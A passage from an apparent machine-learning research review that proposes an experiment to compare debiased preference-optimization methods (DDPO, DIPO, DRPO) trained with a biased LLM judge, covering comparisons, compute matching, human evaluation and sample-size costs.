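Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of DDPO or DIPO, or a direct comparison of the corrected methods. A decisive comparison would use a single judge with a known bias, such as one that prefers Markdown at a rate 20 or more points higher than people do. The reference policy would generate both responses in each pair independently, as IPO's proof requires. The judge would label all the pairs, and people would label a random subset. Repeating the experiment with labels flipped at random, at the same rate as the judge disagrees with people, would show how much it matters whether the errors are systematic or random.

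Several comparisons would then separate explanations that the existing tests confuse:

| Comparison | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| DPO on the human labels alone, against DDPO | Do the judge's labels add anything? |
| Online training with DDPO's implicit reward, against a separate reward model with the same correction | Does a separate reward network help? |
| DIPO, against reinforcement learning on that corrected reward model | Does dropping the Bradley–Terry score help? |
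| DIPO, against DRPO | Is it worth querying the judge on new prompts? |

DDPO's correction applies to any loss based on score gaps, so a developer can make the second comparison without new theory by replacing the implicit gap with the reward model's gap.

A comparison at equal compute would have to count the new responses and verdicts that DIPO needs at every step. DDPO could use the same compute to label more pairs with the judge or try more settings. Each method should have its own $\beta$, chosen with the same held-out human labels, and should be trained several times. Plotting win rate against divergence from the reference policy would show whether a method learned better preferences or only moved further from that policy.

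People would have to judge the final outputs, because an evaluator that shares the training judge's bias will favour the policy that learned it. Xia, Pham, Xu, Afzali and their colleagues all used classifiers, reward models or LLM judges instead. Researchers should also compare how much Markdown each policy writes with how much a policy trained entirely on human labels writes, because a win rate can rise while the bias remains.

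Such a test set is fairly large but affordable. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two win rates near 50% requires about 4,400 human comparisons per method. For ten methods, that comes to at least $44,000 at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per label.
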